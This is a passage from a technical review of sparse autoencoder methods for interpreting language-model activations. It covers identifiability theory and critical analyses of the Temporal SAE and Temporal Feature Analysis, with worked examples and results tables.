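which is 297 for a source active on 1% of tokens and 27 for one active on 10%, but only 0.33 for one active on 90%. Sparse sources of this kind are far from Gaussian, so single activations can identify them. An SAE exploits the same property less directly. When one sparse feature fires alone, the correct dictionary needs one active latent, while a rotated dictionary needs at least two.

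Dependence across time provides information in addition to that from non-Gaussian values. *Sample Dependence-Aware Blind Source Separation for Linear Causal Discovery* (2026) models each source as a whole random process, with independent samples as a special case, so both kinds of information can help separate the sources.

Sparsity helps much less with dense features. If two features are active on every token, both the correct and the rotated dictionary need two latents per token. A preference for sparsity can even select the wrong directions. Suppose two perpendicular features, once centered, independently take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. Along the true directions, their absolute strengths always sum to 2. Along directions rotated by 45 degrees, one strength is always 0 and the other has an absolute value of 1.41, so the wrong dictionary looks sparser. Because these features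 are not Gaussian, ICA could find the true directions from single activations, but an L1 penalty would not. If one feature lasted longer than the other, their lag-one covariance would also give the true directions.

Features that always fire together pose a related problem. In SynthSAEBench, the strength of an active feature varies almost like a Gaussian around a mean of 4 to 5. If two such features fired on exactly the same tokens, single activations would have a Gaussian distribution around one average vector in the plane of the two directions, and many other pairs of directions could produce the same distribution. A sparse dictionary might well use one latent for the average vector and fail to capture the spread. But if one strength drifted slowly through a passage while the other varied from token to token, the lag-one covariance of their variation would separate them, as in the rotation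 example. If the two strengths always kept the same ratio, order would not help, because the data would contain only one source.

The dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied fire on more than 10% of tokens. That is dense for an SAE, but the latents may still be far from Gaussian. Token order is necessary, rather than just convenient, only for features that are close to Gaussian or that fire together in this way. We don't know how many features in real models are like that.

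### More features than dimensions

Single activations can be enough to identify feature directions even under superposition. Wang and Seigal note that if no source is Gaussian, any number of directions can be identified as long as no two lie on the same line. They also showed that with one Gaussian source, almost any choice of up to I(I − 1)/2 directions in I dimensions is still identifiable. For the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench, that limit is 294,528, well above the benchmark's 16,384 features. However, these theorems require independent sources, and the benchmark's features are correlated and hierarchical.

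Knowing the directions is also not enough to recover the strengths. With features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (1, 1) could contain the first two at strength 1 or the third at strength 1.41. A sparse dictionary would choose the third. If the neighboring tokens all contained the feature along (1, 0) at strength 1, the first two features would be more plausible, so the order of tokens would help with encoding.

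Identifiable directions can also take an enormous amount of data to find. Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, studied independent non-Gaussian sources mixed into two dimensions along equally spaced directions. The estimator knows everything except one common rotation angle. With ten sources, the directions are 18 degrees apart, and finding the angle to within 4.5 degrees with 75% probability takes at least 60 million independent samples. The number grows exponentially with the number of sources. The symmetry of the directions cancels the information in all the simpler statistics, and the first cumulants to depend on the angle are of order 20. (Covariances have order 2.)

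The sources in this example are active on every sample. If each were active on only 1% of samples, about 9% of samples would contain exactly one active source and lie along its direction, so without noise 100 samples would almost certainly be enough to find the angle. The example therefore shows a problem for dense features but not for sparse ones.

Token order could make even the dense version easy. Suppose five neighbouring directions have sources with a lag-one correlation of 0.9, the other five have 0.1, and the estimator knows which are which. The lag-one covariance then has eigenvalues of 0.76 and 0.24, and its leading eigenvector points to the middle of the more persistent group. A few thousand consecutive samples would be enough to find the angle. If all ten sources were equally persistent, the lag-one covariance would again give no information about the angle.

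That shortcut works because only one angle is unknown. AMUSE cannot recover the full set of directions under superposition, because it returns at most one per dimension. For example, three sources of equal variance in two dimensions might have directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and lag-one correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The eigenvectors of the lag-one covariance then point to 15 and 105 degrees, which match none of the source directions. If the sources are Gaussian, adding lags does not help. Each lagged covariance is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with only three free entries, so other sets of three directions can reproduce all of them.

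The prospects improve in higher dimensions. Pan and colleagues describe SOBIUM, an extension of SOBI for more sources than observed signals. It looks for directions aⱼ that explain the covariances at all lags together:

C(τ) = Σⱼ rⱼ(τ) aⱼ aⱼᵀ

Here rⱼ(τ) is the covariance of source j with itself τ steps later. Suppose there are at least as many lags, counting lag zero, as sources, and no source's curve rⱼ is a weighted sum of the others. The lagged covariances then determine the space spanned by the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ. By Wang and Seigal's theorem, for almost any choice of up to I(I − 1)/2 directions, the only matrices of the form bbᵀ in this space are the aⱼaⱼᵀ and their rescaled copies. Covariances would then be enough to find the directions even if every source were Gaussian.

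This argument is hard to use on language models. A text of 512 tokens has only 512 lags, far fewer than the benchmark's 16,384 features. Such decompositions can be unique with fewer lags than features, but the argument does not prove that they are here. Curves that all decline smoothly are also hard to tell apart in finite data. Covariances from texts on different topics could supply more matrices if the features remain uncorrelated within each topic.

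The nonlinear theorems do not fill this gap, because they require an observation to determine all its sources. A linear map from 16,384 independent strengths to 768 numbers cannot meet this condition unless the strengths are restricted, for example by sparsity. A 2026 paper, *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow*, lists several more recent results that use sparse influences between sources over time. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem of this kind to language models, but its method also relies on an invertible linear map between activations and concepts. Bhalla and colleagues likewise assume that the language model represents its features through an invertible map. They cite time-contrastive learning and temporal sparse coding as forerunners of the T-SAE.

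## Does rewarding agreement between neighbouring tokens recover lasting features?

During training, the T-SAE's loss rewards part of the dictionary for giving neighbouring tokens similar latent strengths. This makes it easier to tell from the latents which text a token comes from, and only slightly worsens reconstruction. It is less clear whether the latents match lasting features of the language model, because several tests measure something close to what the loss rewards and none uses planted features.

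### The assumed origin of an activation

Bhalla and colleagues start from a speaker who chooses each token τ(t) in the light of the earlier tokens and two sets of hidden variables:

τ(t) = φ(τ(1), …, τ(t − 1), h(t), l(t))

The high-level variables h(t) cover meaning and intent, and the low-level variables l(t) cover token-specific properties such as grammatical gender. The language model represents both in its activation, x(t) = g(h(t), l(t)), where g is an invertible map.

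Bhalla and colleagues add two assumptions. Temporal consistency means that h(t) is about the same at any two tokens of a text. In a sentence about photosynthesis, for example, plant biology is the subject throughout, while "plural noun" applies only to a word or two. The hierarchy assumption is that the high-level variables alone nearly reproduce the activation:

‖g(h(t), 0) − x(t)‖ ≤ ε

The low-level variables supply the remainder.

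Taken literally, the assumptions are too strong. If h is the same at two tokens, both activations lie within ε of the same point, so they are at most 2ε apart. A small ε would make all activations in a text nearly identical, and with a large ε the hierarchy assumption would rule out almost nothing. The assumptions are better read as motivating the design with a weaker claim, that some features last and account for a good part of each activation. Bhalla and colleagues do not derive a recovery guarantee from them, whereas time-contrastive learning has one.

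### The loss

The T-SAE has about 16,000 latents, and a BatchTopK rule keeps 20 active per token on average. The first 20% of the latents form the high-level group and the rest form the low-level group. Write z for the strengths of the high-level latents, V_H for their directions, and f and V for the strengths and directions of the whole dictionary. The nested reconstruction loss is

‖x − V_H z − b‖² + ‖x − V f − b‖²

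This is the loss of a Matryoshka SAE with two levels, so the high-level latents have to reconstruct the activation by themselves.

The contrastive loss is the new part. A training batch contains N pairs, each made up of a token's activation and the one before it. The pairs are in shuffled order, so most come from different texts. Let s_ij be the cosine similarity between the high-level code z of the current token in pair i and that of the previous token in pair j. The loss is

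L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log(exp(s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(s_ij)) − (1/N) Σᵢ log(exp(s_ii) / Σⱼ exp(s_ji))

The first sum makes training a matching task, in which each current token must be matched to its own predecessor among N candidates. The second sum does the same in reverse, matching each predecessor to its current token. Bhalla and colleagues add L to the nested loss with a weight of 1.

Token order matters only in this training step. The trained encoder computes the latents from x(t) alone, as a standard SAE does.

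### A batch of two pairs

Suppose the high-level group has three latents, one each for football, French and commas. One pair comes from a football report and the other from a French recipe, and each pair contains one comma.

| Text | Code of previous token | Code of current token |
|---|---|---|
| Football report | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| French recipe | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |

Both matching similarities are 0.71. The current football token also has a similarity of 0.50 with the previous French token, because both are commas, and the remaining similarity is 0. The loss is 1.00. If the comma latent moves to the low-level group, the matching similarities rise to 1, the others fall to 0, and the loss drops to 0.63. If every token has the same high-level code, the loss is 2 log 2, or 1.39. The loss is therefore lower when neighbouring tokens share a code that differs from the codes in other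 texts.

In a large batch where unrelated tokens have low similarity, the loss is roughly

L ≈ 2 log N − 2 (average s_ii − average s_ij)

Bhalla and colleagues derive a similar linear form in their appendix and suggest it as a possible replacement. This form makes some side effects easy to see. A feature present in nearly every text, such as one for English, raises both averages, so the loss barely rewards it, however long it lasts. Two football reports in the same batch count as a mismatch, so the loss pushes their codes apart, and the code that best satisfies it would identify the text rather than its topic.

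The loss also barely distinguishes between long durations, although neighbouring pairs can separate momentary latents from lasting ones. A latent that is active for a run of n tokens touches n + 1 neighbouring pairs and is active on both tokens in n − 1 of them. It is active on both tokens in a third of these pairs for a run of two tokens, 90% for a run of 20 and 99% for a run of 200.

### What happens with independent samples

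The T-SAE's expected loss depends on the joint distribution of neighbouring activations, unlike a token-wise loss. A standard synthetic data set draws the two activations in a pair independently, so there is no dependence between them for the T-SAE to learn.

To see what the loss rewards instead, let p_ij be the probability exp(s_ij) / Σₖ exp(s_ik) that the matching task assigns to candidate j. With independent draws, the true partner is statistically no different from the other candidates. The expected value of −log p_ii therefore equals the expected average of −log p_ij over all candidates, and for any probabilities that sum to 1,

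(1/N) Σⱼ (−log p_ij) ≥ log N

with equality only if they are all equal. The same holds in the other direction, so the contrastive loss averages at least 2 log N. It reaches this minimum when all the high-level codes are equally similar, for instance when every token has the same code, which carries no information.

Suppose there are two topics, with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each batch contains two pairs of tokens. A constant code has a loss of 1.39. If the tokens in each pair share a randomly chosen topic, the topic codes have a lower average loss of 1.01. If each token's topic is chosen independently, the topic codes' average loss is 1.51, which is higher than the constant code's.

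A test on independent samples would thus penalise the T-SAE for learning informative high-level latents. The penalty might be small. For large batches, it is roughly the variance of the similarity between unrelated tokens. If that similarity had a standard deviation of 0.2, the penalty would be about 0.04, while a perfect code could lower the loss on text by nearly 2. The nested loss also discourages collapse to a constant code, because such a code reconstructs badly. At its original settings, the T-SAE would probably score slightly below a two-level Matryoshka SAE on SynthSAEBench.

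Other settings could do more damage. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the same idea to video, says the contrastive objective competes with reconstruction for the SAE's limited capacity. The balance depends on the weight of the contrastive loss and on its temperature, a number that divides the similarities before the matching task. The T-SAE's formula has no temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.1 would multiply the variance above by 100.

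### Reconstruction and smoothness

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using text from the Pile. They compared them with BatchTopK SAEs and with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 20/80 split. The Matryoshka comparison is more informative because it nearly isolates the effect of the contrastive loss.

For each latent that fires in a text, they find the largest change in strength between neighbouring tokens relative to the change in the activation. Their smoothness score is the average of these values, so a lower score means the latents are smoother.

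| Model | Dictionary | Variance explained | Smoothness, all latents | First 20% | Other 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | T-SAE | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 0.95 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

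The T-SAE loses at most 0.01 of the variance. Its high-level latents are smoother than the Matryoshka SAE's, but its low-level latents are rougher, and the whole dictionary is about as smooth as the others. The contrastive loss seems to separate smoother latents from rougher ones more than it makes the latents smoother overall.

Even the sorting may not be robust. Luo and colleagues trained their own T-SAEs and found the high-level latents smoother than the low-level ones on Gemma-2-2B but rougher on Pythia-160M (0.18 compared with 0.11). Weak firing may also explain some of the smoothness, since a latent that always fires weakly has small changes and so gets a good smoothness score. But Bhalla and colleagues also report measures that do not depend on strength. One of them, the ratio of fast to slow variation in a wavelet decomposition, is 3.85 for the T-SAE's high-level latents and 7.94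 for the Matryoshka SAE's first group, so weak firing can't be the whole explanation.

The contrastive loss optimises something close to smoothness, so a good smoothness score confirms that training worked. It does not show whether the smooth latents correspond to anything in the model.

Flickering can also come from feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over some of a general latent's firings. For example, a latent for cities might not fire on "Paris". The T-SAE's reward for agreement between neighbouring tokens, which might have filled such gaps, did not reduce absorption on a standard measure. Its mean absorption was 0.24 and the Matryoshka SAE's was 0.22, a difference far smaller than the spread of about 0.16 within each.

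### Reading topics from the latents

The main evidence for the T-SAE comes from probes. Bhalla and colleagues took the last 20 tokens of questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They trained probes on each token's latents to predict the subject of the question, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Some probes could use only 1, 5, 10 or 20 latents, and others could use the whole dictionary.

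The T-SAE clearly beat both other SAEs on subject and source question, and did about as well on part of speech. The same pattern appeared on Wikipedia and on a collection of web pages. When each group of latents was probed separately, the subject and source information was mainly in the high-level latents. Part of speech was about equally readable from both groups, so the separation is only partial. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the nested loss, which requires the high-level latents to reconstruct an activation by themselves, so they cannot leave out everything specific to the word.

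The result for source questions is nearly circular. A probe for the question number must be trained on some tokens of a question and tested on others from the same question. It succeeds if tokens from one text have similar codes that differ from those of other texts, and the contrastive loss directly rewards this pattern. The subject probe is a fairer test because many questions share a subject, but the experimenter should still keep all tokens of a question in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the probe could predict the subject from codes specific to that question.

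Better probe scores can also accompany worse recovery. Suppose a model has perpendicular features for football, cricket and tennis, and a dictionary merges them into one latent along their average direction. A probe limited to one latent could detect sport much better with the merged latent than with any of the three correct ones. But the merged latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each true feature, which would lower the MCC in a recovery test. A T-SAE could plausibly merge features this way, because when an article moves from football to cricket, neighbouring tokens would have more similar codes if the two sports shared a latent.

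### Changing the pairs and the split

Bhalla and colleagues also varied the T-SAE's design on Pythia-160M. The table gives the change in results relative to the normal T-SAE, with probes that use five latents on MMLU.

| Change | Subject | Source question | Part of speech | Smoothness of high-level latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner drawn at random from fewer than 25 tokens back | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
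| 50% high-level latents | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| 10% high-level latents | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Squared difference instead of the contrastive loss | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

Pairing tokens that are further apart should favour features that last longer. It made a token's source question much easier to read, but its subject slightly harder. This fits the earlier observation that the loss rewards whatever identifies a text and pushes apart two texts on the same topic. Bhalla and colleagues suggest choosing the distance to suit the application.

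The last row replaces the contrastive loss with ‖z(t) − z(t − 1)‖², which rewards agreement but has no mismatched pairs. The high-level latents can lower this loss by firing more weakly, without telling texts apart, which could explain the worse probe scores. Oddly, this penalty on change produced high-level latents with a smoothness score of about 0.16, rougher than the 0.12 of a Matryoshka SAE without the penalty. The paper labels this row as having no contrastive loss, but the plain Matryoshka SAE is a better control for the effect of removing that loss.

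### Following texts, finding patterns and steering

In one demonstration, Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The T-SAE's most active latents changed at the boundaries between passages and stayed fairly steady within them, while those of the other SAEs fluctuated or stayed on throughout. Some T-SAE latents kept firing in later, unrelated passages. Because the encoder has no memory, either the model's activations still carried information from the earlier passages or those latents are less specific than their descriptions suggest.

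Bhalla and colleagues ran a case study on Anthropic's data set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot responses. They compared latent strengths on the chosen and rejected responses in the first 1,000 examples on harmlessness. Latents for crime and violence were stronger on rejected responses, as expected, but so were latents for transition words and formal language. This led them to check the lengths, and they found that rejected responses averaged 49 tokens, compared with 38 for chosen ones. A public Matryoshka SAE instead highlighted unrelated topics such as bicycle parts. By the researchers' own account, that SAE had more specific latents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss.

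Not all of the latents in this study are abstract. The 15 with the largest differences include one for the word "the", much like the shallow latents that Bhalla and colleagues criticise in other SAEs. Another T-SAE latent, apparently in the high-level group, is described as "words related to Colorado or colon", which suggests that it responds to spelling.

Their steering experiment comes closest to testing whether the model itself uses the latents' directions. For each of 30 concepts, they strengthened one latent in Gemma-2-2B and had a language model grade the output for the presence of the concept and for coherence. The T-SAE achieved a better trade-off between the two than both their own Matryoshka SAE and the public one. For instance, under strong steering towards medical case reports, Gemma still wrote a readable case report with the T-SAE but produced a long string of digits with their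 Matryoshka SAE.

This goes beyond probing because it shows an effect on the model's behaviour, but it is still weak evidence of recovery. The merged sport latent from the earlier example would probably steer text towards sport quite well too. The choice of latents may also have helped the T-SAE. If the numbering puts the high-level group first, as the paper's definition does, that group contains 22 of the 29 T-SAE latents in the published list, compared with 15 of the 29 Matryoshka SAE latents. The first group of a nested dictionary tends to hold more general latents, which may be easier to steer with even without a contrastive loss.

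### A test by another group

Wang and colleagues included a T-SAE in their comparison of dictionaries on Qwen3.5-9B. In a retrieval test, they searched for a passage's neighbour from the same document among candidates of equal length, using pairs that shared few words. With the T-SAE's average latent strengths, they ranked the right passage in the top five 64.1% of the time, the best result for a dictionary that encodes single tokens. A chunk SAE that learns to predict the average activation of the next or previous passage reached 77.0%. The T-SAE's result supports the view that it makes text identity easier to read, on a model and a task that Bhalla and colleagues did not use.

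The T-SAE was the best at detecting reasoning patterns in the original passages. But in the test without cue words, it missed nearly all changes of plan, as did the BatchTopK SAE. Its latent for changes of plan evidently relied on the wording. Wang and colleagues point out that a T-SAE still has to reproduce individual token activations, so its training rewards capturing surface details as well as meaning.

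### A split fixed in advance

Luo and colleagues object that the T-SAE's designer decides before training which latents should carry lasting information. The 20% share is the same for both models, although nobody knows what share of either model's features lasts. In the ablations, raising it to 50% changed the source and part-of-speech scores by almost a tenth. If a model has more lasting features than the high-level group can hold, some must go to the low-level group, where nothing rewards steady firing. If it has fewer, short-lived features will fill the remaining high-level latents because they help lower the reconstruction error in the nested loss.

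Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a single division into two groups. They propose using several levels, such as books, paragraphs, sentences and tokens, but note that this would take more memory and computation. Finer levels would also need training pairs of tokens that are further apart, because a feature that lasts for a sentence and one that lasts for a page look almost the same across neighbouring tokens.

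## Can an activation be split into what the context predicts and what is new?

The T-SAE divides its latents into a lasting group and a short-lived group before training. Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which Lubana and colleagues propose as a remedy for the SAE's independence assumption, instead splits each activation into a combination of earlier activations from the same text and a remainder. In trained dictionaries, the combination changes slowly over a text and the remainder changes quickly. However, averaging earlier activations would produce much of that slowness regardless of what the model represents, and the slow part does not decompose into individual features.

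The conference version of Lubana and colleagues' paper calls the method "Temporal SAE", which can be confused with the T-SAE that Bhalla and colleagues presented at the same conference.

### From past activations to two codes

TFA has one matrix V of latent directions, which it uses for encoding as well as decoding. For each token s it computes

v(s) = ReLU(Vᵀ x(s))

which measures the activation along every direction and sets negative values to zero. An attention layer, like those in the language model itself, then combines the results for the tokens before t. In its simplest form this is

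z_pred(t) = Σ_{s<t} a(t, s) M v(s)

The weights a(t, s) are positive, sum to 1, and are large where a learned comparison gives v(s) and v(t) a high match score. M is a learned matrix that can strengthen, weaken or convert entries before the layer adds them up. The result is the predicted code z_pred(t), and V z_pred(t) is its reconstruction.

TFA subtracts that reconstruction and encodes the remainder as an ordinary SAE would:

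z_new(t) = σ(Vᵀ (x(t) − V z_pred(t)))

Here σ is the TopK or BatchTopK rule. The same dictionary decodes both codes,

x̂(t) = V (z_pred(t) + z_new(t))

and training minimises the average over tokens of

‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² + λ R(z_new(t))

where R is a sparsity penalty, whose place the limit on active latents takes in a TopK or BatchTopK encoder. Nothing limits the number of nonzero entries in the predicted code.

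Suppose the dictionary has perpendicular directions for French, for English, and for the words "quelle" and "surprise". The current token is "surprise", with French at strength 4 and "surprise" at 5. The two earlier tokens are "quelle", with French at 4 and "quelle" at 3, and an English word with English at 4. If attention gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and M changes nothing, the predicted code has French at 3.6, "quelle" at 2.7 and English at 0.4. The remainder then has "surprise" at 5, French at 0.4 and negative values for the other two. A TopK encoder with k = 1 keeps only "surprise". The reconstruction has French at 3.6, close to the correct 4, but it also has a spurious 2.7 of "quelle", which a code of positive strengths can't cancel. Training can reduce this error by making M suppress entries for single words, so that the prediction contains mainly features that persist across tokens.

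The current activation helps to choose the weights that produce the predicted code, so the code is not strictly a prediction. When the name Marie returns after a dozen tokens, attention can match it to its first appearance and copy the code from there. TFA can then count most of the activation as predicted, even though nobody could have forecast from the context that the next word would be "Marie". In Lubana and colleagues' diagram of the method, the current activation is also projected onto the direction that attention produces, so it would influence the size of the predicted part as well. The predicted part is therefore what can be expressed using earlier activations once the current one is known. A real forecast would have to choose its weights from x(t − 1) and earlier activations alone.

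TFA also makes an independence assumption, though a weaker one. Its sparsity term sums a penalty on z_new over tokens, so, as with the SAE's loss, the implied prior treats the new parts of different tokens as independent and identically distributed. The total codes can still depend on each other to any degree. Lubana and colleagues concede that the new parts may not be independent either. After "New", for example, the word "York" is likely, so what is new at one token can make something else likely to be new at the next. M could learn some of these dependences, but a single attention layer can't express all of them. Measuring how well z_new at one token predicts z_new at the next would show how much dependence remains.

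### Reconstruction

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three types of SAE on one billion Gemma-2-2B activations on text from the Pile. The preprint's main text gives the layer as 15, but its appendix gives 12 for Gemma and 15 for Llama, and the appendix is probably right. They also trained a version of TFA with only the predictor. The table gives the squared error as a share of the activations' squared length, and the share of variance explained, on simple stories, web text and code.

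| Dictionary | Error: stories | Error: web | Error: code | Variance: stories | Variance: web | Variance: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE (L1 penalty) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| TopK SAE | 0.155 | 0.144 | 0.154 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.149 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Predictor alone | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| TFA | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

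TFA reconstructs activations about as well as BatchTopK, so the split does not make reconstruction worse. This is not evidence that TFA has a better dictionary, because TFA has an unrestricted code in addition to its sparse one.

The predicted part makes up most of the reconstruction's norm (76% on stories, 81% on web text and 74% on code), but by itself it explains only 11%, 17% and 14% of the variance. The new part explains 64 to 66%.

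Much of this gap probably comes from an offset that all activations share, which adds to their length but not to their variance. The table allows a rough estimate of its size. On stories, TFA's error is 0.139 of the squared length and 27% of the variance, so the variance is about 0.139/0.27 = 0.51 of the squared length, provided that both scores pool the tokens in the same way. The figures for web text and code are 0.66 and 0.61. The average activation would then account for the rest, between a third and a half of the squared length. A predictor can reproduce this average by combining almost any earlier tokens, so its reconstruction can be long without explaining any variance.

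Suppose an activation has a squared length of 10, with 5 from the shared offset, 1 from the topic and 4 from the current word. A predicted part that captured the offset and the topic perfectly would have 60% of the squared length but explain only 20% of the variance, which excludes the offset.

Lubana and colleagues attribute the gap to how slowly the predicted part changes, because a slowly changing signal dominates the error while variance measures changes from token to token. But if the calculation pools many texts, a topic that stays fixed within each text and differs between texts also adds to the variance. In that case, a low share of variance suggests that much of the predicted part is nearly the same in every text.

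They also remark that a norm share of about 80% agrees with the 80% of variance in their projection experiment. But that experiment subtracted the mean activation first, so the most comparable figure here is the variance explained, which is 11 to 17% for the predicted part and 29 to 40% for the predictor trained alone. The 80% is evidently a loose upper bound on what this kind of predictor can achieve.

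### Competition between the parts

The loss depends on the sum of the two reconstructions, so the codes compete to explain the same activation. Lubana and colleagues report that the new part at first accounts for nearly all of the reconstruction, because reconstructing an activation from itself is easier than building it from earlier ones. As the dictionary improves, the predictor catches up, training becomes chaotic for a while, and in successful runs the predicted part comes to dominate. In other runs the new part suddenly dominates again and the predictor is no longer useful. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama-3.1-8B until the team replaced TopK with BatchTopK. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, the predicted part never came to dominate. The team suggests that late layers discard context that is no longer needed to choose the next token.

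The predicted part's share of the norm thus depends partly on how training went and is not purely a measure of how much context Gemma's activations contain. Lubana and colleagues propose a loss with two terms. One trains the predicted part to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the other trains the new part to reconstruct only the remainder. The idea comes from the Kalman filter, an engineering method that tracks a changing quantity by predicting it and then correcting the prediction. This loss would remove the competition and make the split easier to interpret.

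In the successful Gemma run, the predicted and new codes shared a dictionary but mostly used different latents. About 2,000 latents served the predicted code, and about 8,000 mainly served the new code.

### Slow signals and smooth paths

Lubana and colleagues tested whether TFA's two codes correspond to the slow and fast parts of the activations, where the slow part contains whatever varies over periods longer than 20 tokens. They compared the similarity patterns of each code with those of each part. TFA's predicted code scored 0.75 with the slow part and 0.18 with the fast part, while its new code scored 0.19 with the slow part and 0.75 with the fast part. On the same test, standard SAEs scored 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part.

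This is a clear separation, but an average of earlier activations necessarily changes slowly. Even if the activations at different tokens were perpendicular and of equal length, so that nothing lasted from one token to the next, the average of the previous 20 tokens would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the average one token later, because the two share 19 of their 20 terms. A running average of an ordinary SAE's latents would be a suitable baseline. If it also scored about 0.75 with the slow part, attention would have added little.

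The same caution applies to the paths that codes trace through a text. Lubana and colleagues mapped the codes for one short story into three dimensions and measured how much the path wound from token to token. The predicted code scored 2.8, the TopK SAE 87 and the raw activations 77. On chats with an instruction-tuned Gemma, the predicted code scored 2.0 and the raw activations 25, and only the predicted code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. The paper relates the smooth paths to "temporal straightening", an effect seen in brain recordings and language models, where the representation of a sequence follows a straighter path than the raw input. But since the raw activations wind nearly as much as the SAE latents on these maps, most of the smoothness must have come from the predictor.

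### Events in stories

In the next experiment, GPT-5 wrote 50 stories with sudden changes of event and labelled the boundaries. In one story, two girls look at the stars until one opens a laptop and types a Python program. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the mean from each kind of code, then compared the average cosine similarity between tokens in the same event with the average between tokens in different events.

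In the conference version, one of TFA's two codes has a similarity of 0.56 within events and −0.04 across them. The corresponding values are 0.13 and −0.01 for the other TFA code, and 0.13 and 0.02 for the TopK SAE. The 0.56 is in the column labeled as the new code, but the text and the similarity maps show high within-event similarity for the predicted code, so the column headings are probably swapped.

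Two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two from different events, and running averages at nearby tokens overlap more than those at distant tokens. Some of the contrast would therefore appear even if the predictor ignored events. A fairer comparison would use pairs the same distance apart, say ten tokens, with and without an event boundary between them. The similarity maps still give some evidence that events matter, because the predicted codes form blocks that line up with the labelled boundaries, and a running average would blur those edges.

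Lubana and colleagues also added noise to the activations. The blocks in the predicted code became coarser but remained, and TFA's variance explained fell more slowly than the SAEs', which dropped to about zero. Averaging is again a likely cause. If the noise is independent at each token, an equal-weighted average of 20 tokens has a twentieth of the noise variance of a single token.

### Garden-path sentences

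A garden-path sentence at first leads the reader towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "man" looks like a noun until the second "the" shows it is the verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 garden-path sentences, each with a control like "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues averaged each code over the subject phrase, the verb and the object phrase, then computed cosine similarities between these averages.

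They reason that a model can't determine the correct reading before it reaches the object, so it must keep all possible readings until then. The verb's similarity to the subject should therefore be about the same in both sets of sentences, and its similarity to the object should be higher. The table gives the results from the conference version, which does not make clear which set contains the controls.

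| Code | Verb–subject, set A | Verb–subject, set B | Verb–object, set A | Verb–object, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| TopK SAE | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| TFA, new | −0.06 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| TFA, predicted | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The predicted code is the most stable, as they expected, but its stability doesn't establish that it represents the sentence's parse. Gemma processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat", which comes later. If the model initially represents "man" as a noun, a faithful dictionary should do the same, and the code for "man" should then differ between the ambiguous sentence and its control. The shifts in the SAE latents could therefore be correct.

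Averaging alone would also produce the stable pattern, so a code can pass this test without any information about grammar. Suppose the five tokens of "The old man the boat" have perpendicular activations of equal length, and the predicted code at each token is the average of all earlier activations. The verb then has a similarity of 0.71 to the subject phrase and 0.79 to the object phrase. The result is the same for "The sailors man the boat", because it depends only on the positions of the words. The real sentences had 20 to 40 tokens and the real predictor doesn't weight them equally, so these numbers are not an estimate of what TFA should score.

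### A walk on a grid

The preprint includes another experiment that the conference version leaves out. Lubana and colleagues placed nine unrelated words, such as "apple" and "car", on a 3 × 3 grid and gave Gemma a list of the words visited by a 500-step random walk. With enough of the walk in its context, the model begins to predict words that are neighbours on the grid, and a two-dimensional map of its activations resembles the grid. The words were arranged at random, so the order of the list is the model's only source of information about the grid.

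A map of TFA's predicted codes showed the grid clearly, while the SAE latents and TFA's new codes showed it only in part. The walk reaches neighbouring words one after the other, so a running average of the words would also give neighbours similar codes and could produce a grid without any contribution from the model.

A follow-up experiment provides better evidence, because it changes the model's behaviour. The researchers moved the last token's position on the map to that of a different word and checked whether Gemma then predicted the new word's neighbours. Edits to the predicted code worked for 4 of the 9 words, edits to the new code worked for 2 of those 4, and edits based on SAE latents had essentially no effect. The model therefore uses something in the predicted code for this task, at least for some words. But the map is built from the whole code, so the experiment doesn't tie the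 effect to any single latent.

### Does TFA recover features?

TFA's new code can be interpreted like an ordinary SAE's. Lubana and colleagues collected the texts on which each latent fires most strongly, as is usual for SAEs, and found recognisable latents for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang. They did not systematically test how these latents affect the model.

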